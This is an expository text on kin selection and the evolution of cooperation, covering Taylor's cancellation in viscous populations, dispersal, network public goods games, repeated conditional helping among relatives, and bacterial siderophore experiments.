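In most of the games described so far, offspring compete across the whole population, so scaled relatedness κ equals relatedness r. Many organisms, however, settle near where their parents bred. Hamilton called such populations viscous and expected them to favour helping, because neighbours tend to be relatives even if no animal can recognise its kin. But a habitat has room for a limited number of breeders. If help lets a neighbour raise more young and those young stay, they take places that other relatives of the helper would have filled. This competition is why less mixing hindered helping in Wild and West's simulations. Hamilton also saw this problem, and in 1971 he described populations with no room to expand as "rather hostile to altruism".

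### Taylor's cancellation

*Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) worked out how the two effects balance. D. S. Wilson and colleagues had simulated females that helped their neighbours on a grid, and found that helping spread only when it benefited the helper itself, however far offspring moved. Taylor derived the same result for a population divided into patches. In the simplest version, each patch has N females that reproduce asexually. They help or defect, produce offspring according to their payoffs, and die. Each offspring migrates to a distant patch with probability m and otherwise stays home. Natives and immigrants then compete on equal terms for the N breeding places on each patch.

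With N = 10 and m = 0.1, the calculation has three steps.

1. *How closely related are neighbours?* Two breeders on a patch both grew up there with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If they did, they had the same mother one time in ten, and otherwise their mothers were neighbours. Let R be the average relatedness of two offspring from the same patch. Then R = 1/10 + (9/10)r and r = 0.81R, which gives R ≈ 0.37 and r ≈ 0.30.
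2. *What does the helper gain?* An extra offspring for a neighbour is worth r to the helper, or 0.30.
3. *What does the helper lose?* The extra offspring stays at home with probability 0.9 and takes a place from a competitor, which is a native with probability 0.9. A native has an average relatedness of R to the helper, so the expected loss is 0.81R, which is also 0.30.

The gain and the loss are equal for every N and m. Neighbours are related only if both stayed at home, and an extra offspring displaces a relative only if it and the relative both stayed at home. Less migration therefore raises the gain and the loss together. An extra offspring of the helper's own is worth 1 but displaces relatives worth 0.30, so its net value is 0.70. Only the helper's own offspring affect the direction of selection, so κ = 0.

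When a public good costs the helper c and brings a total benefit b, split equally among all N breeders, helping is favoured if b/N > c, meaning the helper's own share exceeds its cost. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1. Before counting displaced relatives, the helper gains 5 × 0.37 − 1 = 0.85. But its help adds four offspring to the patch, which displace relatives worth 1.20 in total, so the gene loses 0.35 overall. Helping needs a benefit above 10, the same as among strangers. Taylor found the same threshold for sexual species, including ants, bees and others in which males have only one copy of each gene.

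When κ is zero, the results for unrelated players also apply to the nonlinear games, so self-sacrifice that benefits only the survivors, as in *Salmonella*, cannot evolve.

### Adults that survive

The cancellation depends on all adults dying each generation. Taylor and Irwin (2000), in *Overlapping generations can promote altruistic behavior*, let each adult survive with probability s and keep its breeding place, so that offspring compete only for the places of adults that died. For help that increases the number of offspring, scaled relatedness is then

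κ = 2s(1 − m)/(N[2 − m(1 − s)] + 2(1 − m)s).

The table again uses N = 10 and m = 0.1. The third column, q, is the helper's expected relatedness to the individual that an extra offspring displaces, with relatedness to strangers counted as zero. The last column, 1 + κ(N − 1), applies to a linear game played by the whole patch. It gives the highest cost at which helping can be favoured, as a multiple of the benefit each member receives from the helper.

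| Adult survival s | Relatedness of neighbours r | Relatedness to the displaced q | κ | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.044 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.075 | 1.68 |

Survival makes neighbours more closely related because surviving adults stay together instead of migrating. Offspring still leave home as often as before, so competition between relatives does not increase as much. In each row, κ equals (r − q)/(1 − q), which is relatedness measured against the individuals with whom a helper's family competes instead of against the whole population. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) recommends this measure, which keeps Hamilton's rule correct when competition is local.

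Longer lives only modestly increase how much a helper can give up. In this life cycle κ is always below 1/(N + 1), so the cost can never reach twice the helper's own share. If the neighbours in the last row competed only with strangers, helping would be favoured up to a cost of 5.1 instead of 1.68. The gap is similar in the earlier 20-player game with increasing returns, where relatedness is also 0.30 when m = 0.1 and s = 0.9. This relatedness would lower the threshold for helping from 61 to 17 per cent under global competition, but lowers it only to 48 per cent under local competition.

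Migration may also evolve. Leaving home is a form of help because it frees a place for a relative, and Taylor and Irwin found that higher adult survival favours more migration. More migration lowers relatedness, but in their model this does not undo the advantage that survival gives to helping. They suggest that this may apply to social insects, whose queens often live much longer than the workers. Long-lived queens may sometimes have evolved before sterile workers, rather than after them as biologists usually think, because help that increases a breeder's output evolves more easily when breeders live long.

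### When κ is negative

The result changes if help keeps neighbours alive instead of giving them more offspring. An extra offspring may migrate, but a surviving adult always keeps its place at home. The offspring it shuts out is a native with probability 0.9, so q is now 0.9R. With s = 0.5 this is 0.415, slightly more than the relatedness between neighbours, 0.401, so κ is about −0.02. Helping is then favoured only if its cost to the helper is less than 0.79 times the helper's own share. Help that would spread among strangers can therefore fail among relatives. According to Taylor and Irwin, it makes no difference whether the cost reduces the helper's survival or its number of offspring, as long as evolution has already balanced the two against each other.

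Competition is even more local when each patch sends out the same total number of young, however well its members did, because food or space limits them before they leave. Every extra offspring then displaces one from the same patch. This sets q equal to R, and κ becomes −1/(N − 1) whatever the relatedness. At that value, selection depends on how a player does compared with the average of its co-players. A good that everyone shares equally does not change this comparison, so helping affects it only through the helper's cost. Peña and colleagues show that for a public good shared by the whole group, with any benefit curve, defection dominates when κ is at or below −1/(n − 1). Microbiologists have also varied the scale of competition in experiments with bacteria.

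Less extreme negative values of κ raise the effective cost, while positive values reduce it. In a group of ten with κ = −0.05, relatives help as often as strangers would at 1.8 times the cost.

### Mixing before competing

Helping is more likely to be favoured if the beneficiaries disperse before they compete. In one version of Taylor's model, the offspring play the game just before they migrate. Each of the N mothers has j young, so Nj young share the good. The total benefit b must still exceed N times the cost, but each helper's own share is now only b/(Nj), which can be just over 1/j of the cost. With four young per mother, a helper can give up almost four times what it gets back.

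This gives κ = (j − 1)/(Nj − 1), or 3/39 in the example, the same formula as for the *Salmonella* cells with unrelated founders. Sisters count in full, and the additional relatedness from mothers being neighbours cancels out as before. The timing of help therefore matters as much as the overall amount of migration.

Relatives can also avoid competing with each other by dispersing together. If a group splits and its parts settle elsewhere, the members of each part remain neighbours but compete with other groups for space. In the limit where groups of relatives compete only against groups of strangers, κ equals r. Each of ten neighbours with a relatedness of 0.30 could then bear a cost up to 3.7 times its own share of the benefit, while Taylor's life cycle allows no more than the share itself. Lehmann, Perrin and Rousset (2006) note in *Population demography and the evolution of helping behaviors*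 that this way of dispersing is common in social species.

Their paper also considers groups that can expand through helping. Expansion greatly weakens competition among kin, since the additional young no longer have to displace anyone. But in their model with chance fluctuations in group size, helping usually evolved only under stringent conditions when fecundity was too low to bring groups to their maximum size. Room to grow is also not enough by itself. Taylor and Irwin point out that if a patch with many helpers is 5 per cent larger but attracts 5 per cent more immigrants, the helpers gain nothing from its size.

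### Dispersal that responds to helping

A more recent model, from Prigent and Mullon's *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, lets offspring decide whether to leave according to how helpful their parents' group was. As in Taylor's model, groups of N adults share a public good and then die. Offspring leave with probability d_k if k of the N adults helped, and some of those that leave die on the way. Both the probability of helping and all the values of d_k can evolve.

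Where nobody helps yet, selection favours slightly more helping if

(B/N − c) + κ(N − 1)B/N + A > 0,

where B is the total benefit from a single helper. The term A is the effect of helping on competition through dispersal alone, and it would be present even if the help had no cost or benefit. If offspring leave equally often whatever the adults did, κ and A are both zero and Taylor's condition returns. If they leave more often when one adult helped than when none did, both terms can be positive. The extra young then go elsewhere instead of crowding out their relatives.

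In one example with groups of four, each helper loses 0.3 and gets back 0.25, so ordinary dispersal would eliminate helping. Prigent and Mullon started with a population of defectors whose offspring left more often when there were more helpers, and helping rose to 100 per cent. The result depended mostly on the first step in this dispersal response, from no helpers to one, and on the risk of travelling. When travel is risky, most young stay at home, so competition among kin is severe and reducing it is valuable. When travel carried little risk, helping rarely took over.

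The shape of the benefit curve also matters. With increasing returns, responsive dispersal lowered, and sometimes removed, the threshold that helping had to pass. With diminishing returns, it raised the stable level of helping. In some of these cases the population split into outright helpers and defectors. Helpers left home less often than defectors on average, but their dispersal rose more steeply with the number of helpers in the group.

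This explanation is weakest on how the response first evolves. In a population of defectors, no offspring meets a helpful group, so selection cannot shape its reaction to one. In simulations with 125 groups, chance changes in these unused responses sometimes let helping take over and sometimes let it collapse. Prigent and Mullon think it more likely that animals first evolved to leave crowded places, and that helping makes a place crowded. Meerkats fit this idea because help increases the size of their groups and subordinates leave larger groups more readily. There is little direct evidence that animals respond to the amount of help itself.

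Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, modelled whether helping is favoured in large groups when helpers tend to leave defectors. Defectors' offspring migrate at a fixed rate, but helpers' offspring migrate more as the share of defectors in the group, x, rises. The additional migration is proportional to x^h, where h measures how tolerant helpers are. If background migration is rare, this additional migration promotes helping when h is below 2 and hinders it when h is above 2. In a group that is half defectors, the additional migration is half its maximum when h = 1, and helpers leave early enough to gather in better groups. When h = 3 it is only an eighth of its maximum, and most helpers leave too late.

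The two models favour opposite movements because moving has a different effect in each. In Kroumi's model, only helpers react, and they gain better partners by moving. In Prigent and Mullon's, everyone can react, and the benefit comes from sending surplus relatives away.

### Networks and overlapping groups

Individuals often belong to several groups at once. Theorists represent this with a network, in which each node is an individual, or with a hypergraph, whose links can join three or more individuals in one game. Strategies spread locally, usually under a death–birth rule in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, with chances that depend on their payoffs. Helping is "favoured" here if a single helper is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect.

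Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, studied large populations in which everyone belongs to g groups of n players. For a linear public good with total benefit b and cost c, they found that selection favours helping when

b/c > ng/(g + 1).

When each individual belongs to two groups of three, the benefit must exceed twice the cost for helping to be favoured, compared with three times the cost in a well-mixed population. This advantage shrinks as individuals join more groups, because each partner is then less likely to be a close relative.

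This threshold fits the linear condition with κ = 1/[g(n − 1)], which is 1/4 in the example. The same κ also gives the right answer when a helper benefits only its co-players. But κ is lower than relatedness. In each group, a helper has on average 1/(g − 1) more helping co-players than a defector, so r = 1/[(g − 1)(n − 1)], which is 1/2 in the example. Local competition therefore cancels only half of the relatedness here, partly because only one individual dies at a time and the others survive, as in Taylor and Irwin's patches.

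Such translations are well established for simpler networks. Grafen (2007) reanalysed an earlier result about cooperation on a network by first calculating the costs and benefits and then the relatedness of the players. Grafen and Archetti (2008) gave formulas for calculating relatedness from dispersal in a wider class of networks. In these models, "descent" can include copying, since players may copy successful neighbours instead of being their offspring. Relatedness then measures how likely two players are to have copied the same source.

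With nonlinear returns, a single κ no longer gives the correct threshold. Suppose that each helper in a group of three adds twice as much as the one before, and let b be the total benefit from the first. With two groups per individual, Sheng and colleagues' formula puts the threshold for b/c at 0.93, whereas using κ = 1/4 at every frequency of helpers gives 1.09. If each helper instead adds half as much as the one before, the correct threshold is 3.22, but using κ = 1/4 gives 2.82. The results differ because the players are outright helpers or defectors, so associations among three players also matter.

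Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived a condition for when selection favours helping in linear games on networks of any shape. Each individual runs one game with all its neighbours and joins the games they run. A helper contributes c to every game it plays, and each game multiplies the contributions by a fixed factor before sharing them out. On a large square lattice where each game has nine players, selection under the death–birth rule favours helping if this factor exceeds about 5.79, compared with 9 in a large well-mixed population. The difference corresponds to an average κ of about 0.07.

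Wang and Su base their condition on coalescence times, which measure how far back two individuals' strategies must be traced to reach a common source. A shorter time means a closer relationship, so these times measure relatedness. On an irregular network, individuals differ in how many games they play and how often others copy them, so each pair needs its own weight and the times cannot be reduced to one number.

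A low threshold for helping is not always due to relatedness. In a star network, one hub has many neighbours with no other links. Under the death–birth rule, the outer individuals always copy the hub and the hub always copies one of them, so only the outer individuals compete with each other. Each plays in a two-player game with the hub and in the hub's large game. They all receive the same benefit from the large game, so it gives none of them an advantage. A helper therefore contributes 2c in total and gains an edge only from its half share of the benefit its contribution produces in the small game. Even without counting any benefit to relatives, this share exceeds 2c when the factor is above 4, so selection favours helping above that threshold.

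Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight members. Under each of three rules for how strategies spread, more than 98 per cent had a threshold of 30 or less. No group on these networks has more than eight members, so at any factor above eight, a helper's own share of the benefit exceeds its contribution. The survey therefore shows that network structure rarely makes helping impossible, but not that it makes costly helping easy. The only networks that never support helping are those in which everyone is linked to everyone else. All players then receive the same benefit from every game, and κ is −1/(n − 1), as on a patch that sends out a fixed number of young.

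Groups of different sizes can produce further outcomes unrelated to kinship. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026), Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues combined two-player and three-player games. If returns diminish in one game and increase in the other, a well-mixed population can have two stable states, one where everyone helps and one with a mixture of helpers and defectors. Neither game alone produces both states. The researchers also found that networks with a few very well-connected individuals promote helping, though how much depends on where the first helpers are.

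## Repeated public goods games among partly related players

In the games described so far, a group usually plays only once. But many social animals hunt, share food or defend a territory with the same companions repeatedly, and can stop helping when too few others join in. A gene for such conditional helping can spread at a much lower relatedness than a one-round game requires.

### Helping only while others help

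The same n players repeat the earlier linear public goods game for T rounds, with cost c and total benefit b per helper. Conditional helpers help in the first round, and in each later round if at least τ members helped in the round before. Defectors never help. Help lasts for all T rounds if the group has at least τ conditional helpers, and stops after one round if it has fewer. Although the payoff in each round is linear in the number of helpers, the total payoff jumps when the number of conditional helpers reaches τ, as in the group hunt.

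In the group of five with b = 3 and c = 1, a helper loses 0.4 per round by helping. With τ = 3 and ten rounds, what a player gains by being a conditional helper depends on how many of its co-players are:

- With two, its own help keeps the others helping. It gets 0.8 in each of ten rounds, whereas a defector would get 1.2 once.
- With three or four, help continues without it, so it would gain 4 by defecting.
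- With one or none, help stops after the first round whatever it does, and it loses 0.4.

Among strangers, conditional helpers decline if they make up less than about 11 per cent of the population. Above that level, their share settles at about 63 per cent. A stricter strategy that requires all five players to help is stable once everyone uses it, because a defector ends the help and gets 2.4 instead of 20. But when conditional helpers are rare and groups form at random, each is almost always the only one in its group. It loses 0.4 in the first round and can't recover the loss, however long the game lasts.

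### How relatives get help started

Pairs show most simply how relatedness solves this problem. Suppose a helper loses c and gives its partner b, and that a rare conditional helper's partner has the same gene with probability r. If it does, each gets b − c in every round. If not, the helper loses c once. The gene spreads if

rT(b − c) > (1 − r)c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds, r need only exceed 1/21, compared with 1/3 in a single round.

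In a larger group, let P_k be the probability that exactly k of a rare conditional helper's co-players share its gene, and let u_k = (k + 1)b/n − c be its payoff per round. The gene spreads if

T × (sum of P_k u_k for k ≥ τ − 1) + (sum of P_k u_k for k < τ − 1) > 0.

The first sum covers groups where help continues, and the second covers groups where it stops after one round.

Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, worked out these probabilities for human foragers. In their model, people live in small bands whose members come at random from a much larger group with a common language, and a few people migrate between these larger groups. With ℓ = 1/r − 1, the probabilities are

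P_0 = ℓ/(n − 1 + ℓ) and P_k = P_(k−1) × (n − k)/(n − 1 − k + ℓ).

The table applies them to the group of five with r = 0.1 and τ = 3.

| Co-players with the gene | Probability | Payoff per round | Rounds of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | −0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 23.1% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.8 | T |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.4 | T |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.0 | T |

The first two rows contribute an average loss of 0.231, and the other three contribute a gain of 0.071 per round. Conditional help therefore spreads if the game lasts more than 3.3 rounds on average, although only one helper in 13 is in a group where help continues. In a single-round game, r would have to exceed 1/6 for help to spread.

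The number of rounds needed rises steeply as relatedness falls, especially if the strategy demands many helpers.

| Relatedness | Two must help | Three must help | All five must help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 58 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 15 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 21 | 99 | 52,000 |

As in the group hunt, these figures apply only if a single mutation turns a defector into a full conditional helper. If each mutation changed behaviour only slightly, relatedness would have to exceed 1/6 no matter how many rounds followed.

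### Large groups with many migrants

Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, asked whether conditional help can also start in large groups. Their population consists of many groups of n asexual individuals. Each group in the next generation descends from one existing group, and groups with higher average fitness are more likely to be that parent group. Each new member's parent is chosen from the parent group with probability proportional to fitness. A share m of individuals then move to random groups.

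Successful groups therefore leave more descendant groups. This avoids the cancellation in Taylor's model, where extra offspring take places from their relatives. Relatedness is about 1/(1 + 2nm), so it depends mainly on nm, the number of migrants each group receives per generation.

In this game, each helper's benefit b goes only to the other members, and conditional helpers continue if the share of helpers was at least c/b, roughly the share at which the benefit a helper receives covers the cost c of helping. They only need to remember whether they gained overall when they last helped, without recognising individuals or remembering what each one did. With this threshold, a player always does better by defecting than by helping, because a helper whose contribution is just enough to keep the others helping gains almost nothing from the later rounds. Conditional help therefore cannot spread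 among unrelated players, even when it is common.

In large groups under weak selection, the condition for rare conditional helpers to spread is

r + (T − 1)r(1 − c/b)^(1/r) > c/b.

With one round this is Hamilton's rule, and the later rounds add the second term. For c/b = 1/3, the critical relatedness falls from 0.33 with one round to 0.18 with ten, 0.11 with a hundred and 0.07 with a thousand. When the number of rounds T is very large, the critical relatedness is roughly −ln(1 − c/b)/ln T, so even a tenfold increase in T eventually lowers it only slightly.

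Schonmann and colleagues also calculated the critical relatedness for groups of 20 in which four members must help, with c/b = 1/5. The last column gives the corresponding maximum share of individuals that can migrate each generation.

| Rounds | Critical relatedness | Highest migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.087 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 32% |
| 500 | 0.024 | 42% |

Many biologists had thought that so much migration would rule out altruism unless individuals could recognise their kin. One review quoted in the paper put the limit at less than one successful migrant for every two populations over a population's lifetime. Schonmann and colleagues attribute this belief to a focus on one-round linear games.

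They also corrected a 1988 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which conditional help could hardly ever start in large groups. That model treated each co-player as kin with probability r, independently of the others. In a group of 50 with r = 0.1, a rare helper would then have about a one in 76,000 chance of being in a group where at least a third of the members are helpers. But if two members share a recent ancestor in the group, other members probably descend from it too. With the distribution of kin that migration produces, the chance is about one in 24.

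The result depends on the group repeating the same activity many times and on helpers giving up quickly. If helpers stop only after ten failures, a thousand rounds benefit them no more than a hundred would if they stopped after the first. An altruistic gene can also spread when rare without taking over. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2011), in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration*, distinguished two migration thresholds. Below the lower one, the gene can replace its rival, and between the two, both genes typically end up coexisting.

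### How many rounds are enough?

Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, reduced the condition to a formula that works for many kinds of payoff. Let θ be the share of members that must help for help to continue. When groups are large and relatedness is low, a rare helper is in such a group with probability (1 − θ)^(1/r − 1). Most of these groups are only just above the threshold, so one can use the payoff at the threshold for all of them. Conditional help then spreads if

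T > (loss/gain) × [(1 − θ)^(−(1/r − 1)) − 1].

The loss is how much a helper loses in a round when almost nobody else helps, and the gain is how much it gains in a round when the share of helpers is exactly θ. If the loss and gain are equal and relatedness is 0.07, the rule requires 18 rounds when a fifth of the group must help, 45 when a quarter must, and about 10,000 when half must.

This version assumes that groups keep a fixed size. If helpful groups grow, crowding later reduces their members' fitness and offsets some of the benefit. In one simulation with groups of about 80, a threshold of one fifth and a relatedness of 0.116, the rule adjusted for crowding predicted that help would need 9.0 rounds to spread, and it needed 7.7. When Schonmann and Boyd made local crowding five times as strong, relatedness hardly changed, but help could not spread with any number of rounds. Where help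 spread in their simulations, the predictions ranged from 27 per cent too low to 17 per cent too high.

Because the result is so sensitive to relatedness, it is hard to say whether conditional help could have started among human foragers. Boyd and colleagues cite two genetic estimates of relatedness within groups that share a language, 0.01 and 0.07. In a band of ten where three must help and b is four times c, their probabilities imply that help needs about seven rounds to start at the higher estimate and about 400 at the lower one. If eight must help, it needs about 800 rounds even at the higher estimate. Food sharing might happen often enough to meet some of these figures, but warfare probably would not. Boyd and colleagues conclude that conditional help can start only if bands are small and relatedness is near the top of the estimated range.

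The strategies that spread most easily also tolerate many defectors, so they usually produce a population in which only a minority help. Schonmann and Boyd compare this to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They think punishment better explains cases where nearly everyone takes part, such as warfare among the Turkana, who have no formal institutions to compel them. If people punish defectors whenever a few others are willing to do the same, a minority of punishers can make the whole group help. This explanation fits the calculations, but they do not show that human punishment evolved this way.

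### What relatedness leaves out

*Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (Boyd and Schonmann, 2019) uses repeated public goods games to argue that Hamilton's rule can mislead. As in the groups of three, relatedness alone does not determine how often rare helpers reach a threshold.

Boyd and Schonmann accept that the regression version of the rule gives the right direction of selection, but point out that its fitted cost and benefit depend on how helpers are distributed among groups. In the five-player game with τ = 3 and ten rounds, when helpers are rare and relatedness is 0.1, the fitted cost is 0.04 and the fitted benefit is 5.2, so the rule correctly predicts that helping will spread. Using those values at a relatedness of 0.05 would give the same prediction, since 0.05 × 5.2 exceeds 0.04. But at that relatedness the fitted cost is 0.26 and the fitted benefit is 3.4,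 so helping declines.

Boyd and Schonmann say that regression and a direct calculation of helpers' average payoff are both mathematically correct, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. For a quick estimate, they suggest taking a measured relatedness and assuming the distribution of helpers that limited migration produces. This works reasonably well even in groups of ten. Hamilton might not have objected, since Boyd recalls him saying at a 1982 conference that he would be quite happy if his rule held only for weak selection and additive effects.

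### When kinship weakens a threat

Greater relatedness makes conditional help easier to start in all these models, which treat players as equals. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found in *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023) that greater relatedness can have the opposite effect when some players help more efficiently than others.

Their main model is a repeated two-player game in which each player can pay a cost to benefit the other. After each round, another follows with probability ω. Mutual help depends on the GRIM strategy, in which a player helps until someone defects and then never helps again. Suppose both players can give a benefit of 3, but helping costs the efficient player 0.5 and the other player 1. In a single round, helping a relative is worthwhile for the efficient player if relatedness r exceeds 1/6, and for the other if r exceeds 1/3.

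When r is below 1/6, relatedness makes mutual help easier to sustain, lowering the value that ω must exceed from 0.33 among strangers to 0.24 at r = 0.1. When r is between 1/6 and 1/3, however, the efficient player does better by helping regardless of what its partner does, so it would not carry out a threat to stop. Its partner can then defect without losing that help, and mutual help is impossible however long the game lasts. The efficient player gets −0.5 per round and its partner gets 3. When r is above 1/3, both players always help.

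Zhang and colleagues also simulated pairs on 200 islands with ten individuals each. Without mutation, the share of helpful acts fell from about 0.7 to 0.2 as relatedness rose from 0 to 0.2, then slowly recovered to 0.5. This is weaker support than it seems, because offspring compete locally, as in Taylor's model, which may account for part of the fall. Much of the fall also seems to occur below r = 1/6, where the analysis predicts that kinship supports mutual help.

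In the mathematical analysis, the mechanism also operates in groups, but usually in a milder form. Take a linear public goods game with five players and a cost of 1, in which four players each produce a total benefit of 4 by helping and the fifth produces 3. The four help regardless of what others do once r exceeds 1/16, but the fifth does so only above 1/6. At r = 0.1, the fifth defects because the other four will help anyway. If two players produce 3 instead of one, each can still threaten to stop helping if the other does, and everyone can keep helping if ω exceeds 0.22. At r = 0.05, all five can make this threat, and ω needs to exceed only 0.08. So in a long game, kinship prevents full cooperation only when exactly one player still needs a threat to keep helping, and the group then loses only that player's help.

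The effect also seems unlikely in large, weakly related groups, where the relatedness at which a player always helps is close to that player's cost-to-benefit ratio. When relatedness is below 0.1, only players whose help is worth more than about ten times its cost would give up their threats. The results for groups are also less certain than those for pairs. Zhang and colleagues add a relative's whole payoff to a player's own. This shortcut can give wrong answers, and they checked it against standard inclusive fitness only in the two-player game.

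In 2018, Manon Schweinfurth and Michael Taborsky found experimental evidence that relatedness can reduce cooperation in Norway rats. They suggested coercion, trading of different services or correlated payoffs as possible reasons. Zhang and colleagues propose testing whether unequal costs and benefits could be another reason.

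## Bacterial public goods: experiments and comparative tests

Researchers can set relatedness in bacteria by choosing how many strains go into each culture, which they usually can't do with wasps or rats. They can then follow selection over many generations within weeks. They can also look for traces of past selection in the genomes of wild bacteria. Laboratory experiments show that relatedness can favour costly secretion, but it is harder to tell how much of the secretion in nature it explains.

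### Secreted molecules as public goods

Iron often limits bacterial growth because most of it is insoluble. Many species therefore release siderophores, molecules that bind iron outside the cell. Any cell with a matching receptor can take up the iron-bound molecule, even if it makes no siderophores itself. West, Diggle and colleagues (2007), in *The Social Lives of Microbes*, list more than a dozen other products that may be public goods, including enzymes that destroy antibiotics and polymers that hold biofilms together. At the time, hardly anyone had tested whether these other products were social.

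The usual test compares a strain that produces the public good with a mutant that does not. For pyoverdine, the main siderophore of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, producers did better than mutants when each strain grew alone with little iron, so the molecule is beneficial. Mutants did better when iron was plentiful, so making the molecule also lowers fitness. In mixed cultures with little iron, mutants can use the producers' pyoverdine without making their own, and so become more common.

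Even a molecule that passes this test may have other functions. For example, siderophores can starve competitors that lack the right receptor. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, call a trait cooperative only if selection favours it at least partly because it benefits others, so a waste product that another strain eats does not qualify.

Experimenters vary relatedness (r) by dividing a population among many tubes and changing the number of founders in each, as in the self-destruction experiment with *E. coli*. Relatedness is 1 with one founder per tube and about 1/2 with two random founders.

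### Relatedness and the scale of competition

Griffin, West and Buckling (2004), in *Cooperation and competition in pathogenic bacteria*, used this method with pyoverdine producers and non-producers. They started tubes from either one clone or two, and ran each treatment under both global and local competition. Under global competition, they pooled the tubes before drawing the next founders, so tubes that grew better supplied more founders. Under local competition, every tube supplied the same number, however well it had grown.

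In a hypothetical example, suppose that producers make up half the population and that a tube containing only producers grows twice as dense as one containing only non-producers. A mixed tube reaches an intermediate density, but only 20 per cent of its cells are producers by the end. The table gives the share of producers among the next founders.

| Founders per tube | Global competition | Local competition |
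|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 50% |
| Two | 43% | 35% |

Starting each tube from one founder instead of two raises the share of producers by 23 percentage points under global competition but by only 15 under local competition. Under local competition every tube counts equally, so producers gain nothing from helping their clonemates grow. The same competition between relatives cancels the advantage of helping in Taylor's model.

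In the experiment, too, more siderophore production evolved at higher relatedness and less under local competition, and relatedness had a smaller effect when competition was more local. According to West and colleagues, producers outcompeted non-producers only at the higher relatedness.

Limited diffusion alone cannot explain this result. If producers had kept enough of the iron to cover their costs, they would have won in the two-clone treatment as well. Griffin and colleagues varied relatedness and the scale of competition, and confirmed the direction of both effects. They did not confirm the exact threshold in Hamilton's rule, because they did not measure b and c separately and check whether producers began to win at the predicted r.

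The benefit and cost also change with the make-up of the culture. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) mixed producers and non-producers in different proportions. The more non-producers there were at the start, the worse they did relative to producers, and the less the whole culture grew. A culture with many producers grows more, which gives non-producers more time to exploit them. Shortening the growth period weakened the effect of frequency. In the linear game with fixed payoffs, by contrast, the advantage of defecting is the same at every frequency.

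### Cheating depends on the environment

Most of this evidence comes from one artificial setting. Harrison, McNally and colleagues (2017), in *Optimised chronic infection models demonstrate that siderophore ‘cheating’ in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, reviewed 36 experiments on siderophore cheating in this species. All but two used much the same medium, designed so that bacteria needed siderophores to grow.

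Ten of the experiments also used the same non-producing strain, PAO6609, which had been made earlier by exposing bacteria to ultraviolet light. When Harrison and colleagues sequenced its genome, they found the expected damage to the pyoverdine genes, but also 90 single-letter changes elsewhere, some of them in genes for metabolism, movement and communication between cells. Mutations that merely slow growth can distort any estimate of how much making siderophores reduces fitness, but they cannot explain why a non-producer outgrows producers in mixed cultures and grows less than they do when the two are cultured separately.

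Harrison and colleagues then tested two mutants with precise deletions, one lacking pyoverdine and the other lacking both of the species' siderophores. They grew both in four models of chronic infection: artificial lung mucus, pieces of pig airway, and liquid and solid imitations of a wound. A cheat should do worse than the producer when alone but at least as well when the two are mixed. Only the pyoverdine mutant in artificial mucus met this definition, and only after 48 hours. In the solid wound model, both mutants did as well as the producer whether alone or mixed. Iron was probably easy to obtain there, so siderophores gave no benefit for a cheat to exploit.

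More viscous surroundings can favour the production of siderophores such as pyoverdine, but not necessarily by raising relatedness. In a 1,200-generation experiment, cells that made no pyoverdine became common only in liquid media with little iron. In highly viscous media, cells that made more than the usual amount became common. Viscosity raises relatedness by keeping clonemates together, but it also slows the diffusion of siderophores, so producers may keep more of what they make. Overproducers also became more common when the researchers added iron to reduce the burden of production, so their success in viscous media does not by itself show that relatedness was responsible.

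A public good may also benefit other species. O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018), in *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, grew *P. aeruginosa* with a community of compost microbes, in conditions where siderophores also made the environment less toxic for other species. Non-producers grew regardless of how closely related the *Pseudomonas* cells were. Their model explains this result by showing that relatedness within a species matters less when other species share the good.

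Wild producers can restrict who benefits. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, measured pyoverdine production in 315 *Pseudomonas* isolates from soil and ponds. About 9 per cent made little or none, and such strains occurred in 14 of the 16 communities. Non-producers had genes for several pyoverdine receptors, which let them take up other strains' pyoverdines. However, producers made different types of pyoverdine, and each type fitted only some receptors. Cheating therefore seems to occur in nature, but the linear game assumes that the whole group shares the benefit equally, whereas only some neighbours can use a given pyoverdine.

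### Linked and mobile genes

In *Kin selection, quorum sensing and virulence in pathogenic bacteria*, Rumbaugh, Trivedi and colleagues (2012) tested how relatedness among bacteria affects selection on quorum sensing in live mice. In quorum sensing, bacteria release signal molecules and respond once enough have built up, often by secreting enzymes. High relatedness favoured normal *P. aeruginosa*, while low relatedness favoured a mutant that could not detect the signal, because it could exploit the enzymes released by normal cells.

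However, quorum sensing controls several hundred genes in this species, and some of them benefit only the cell that expresses them. A mutant that does not respond to the signal saves the resources needed to make the public goods but also loses these private benefits. Several researchers have suggested that this shared control keeps cooperation stable even when relatedness is too low for kin selection to maintain it.

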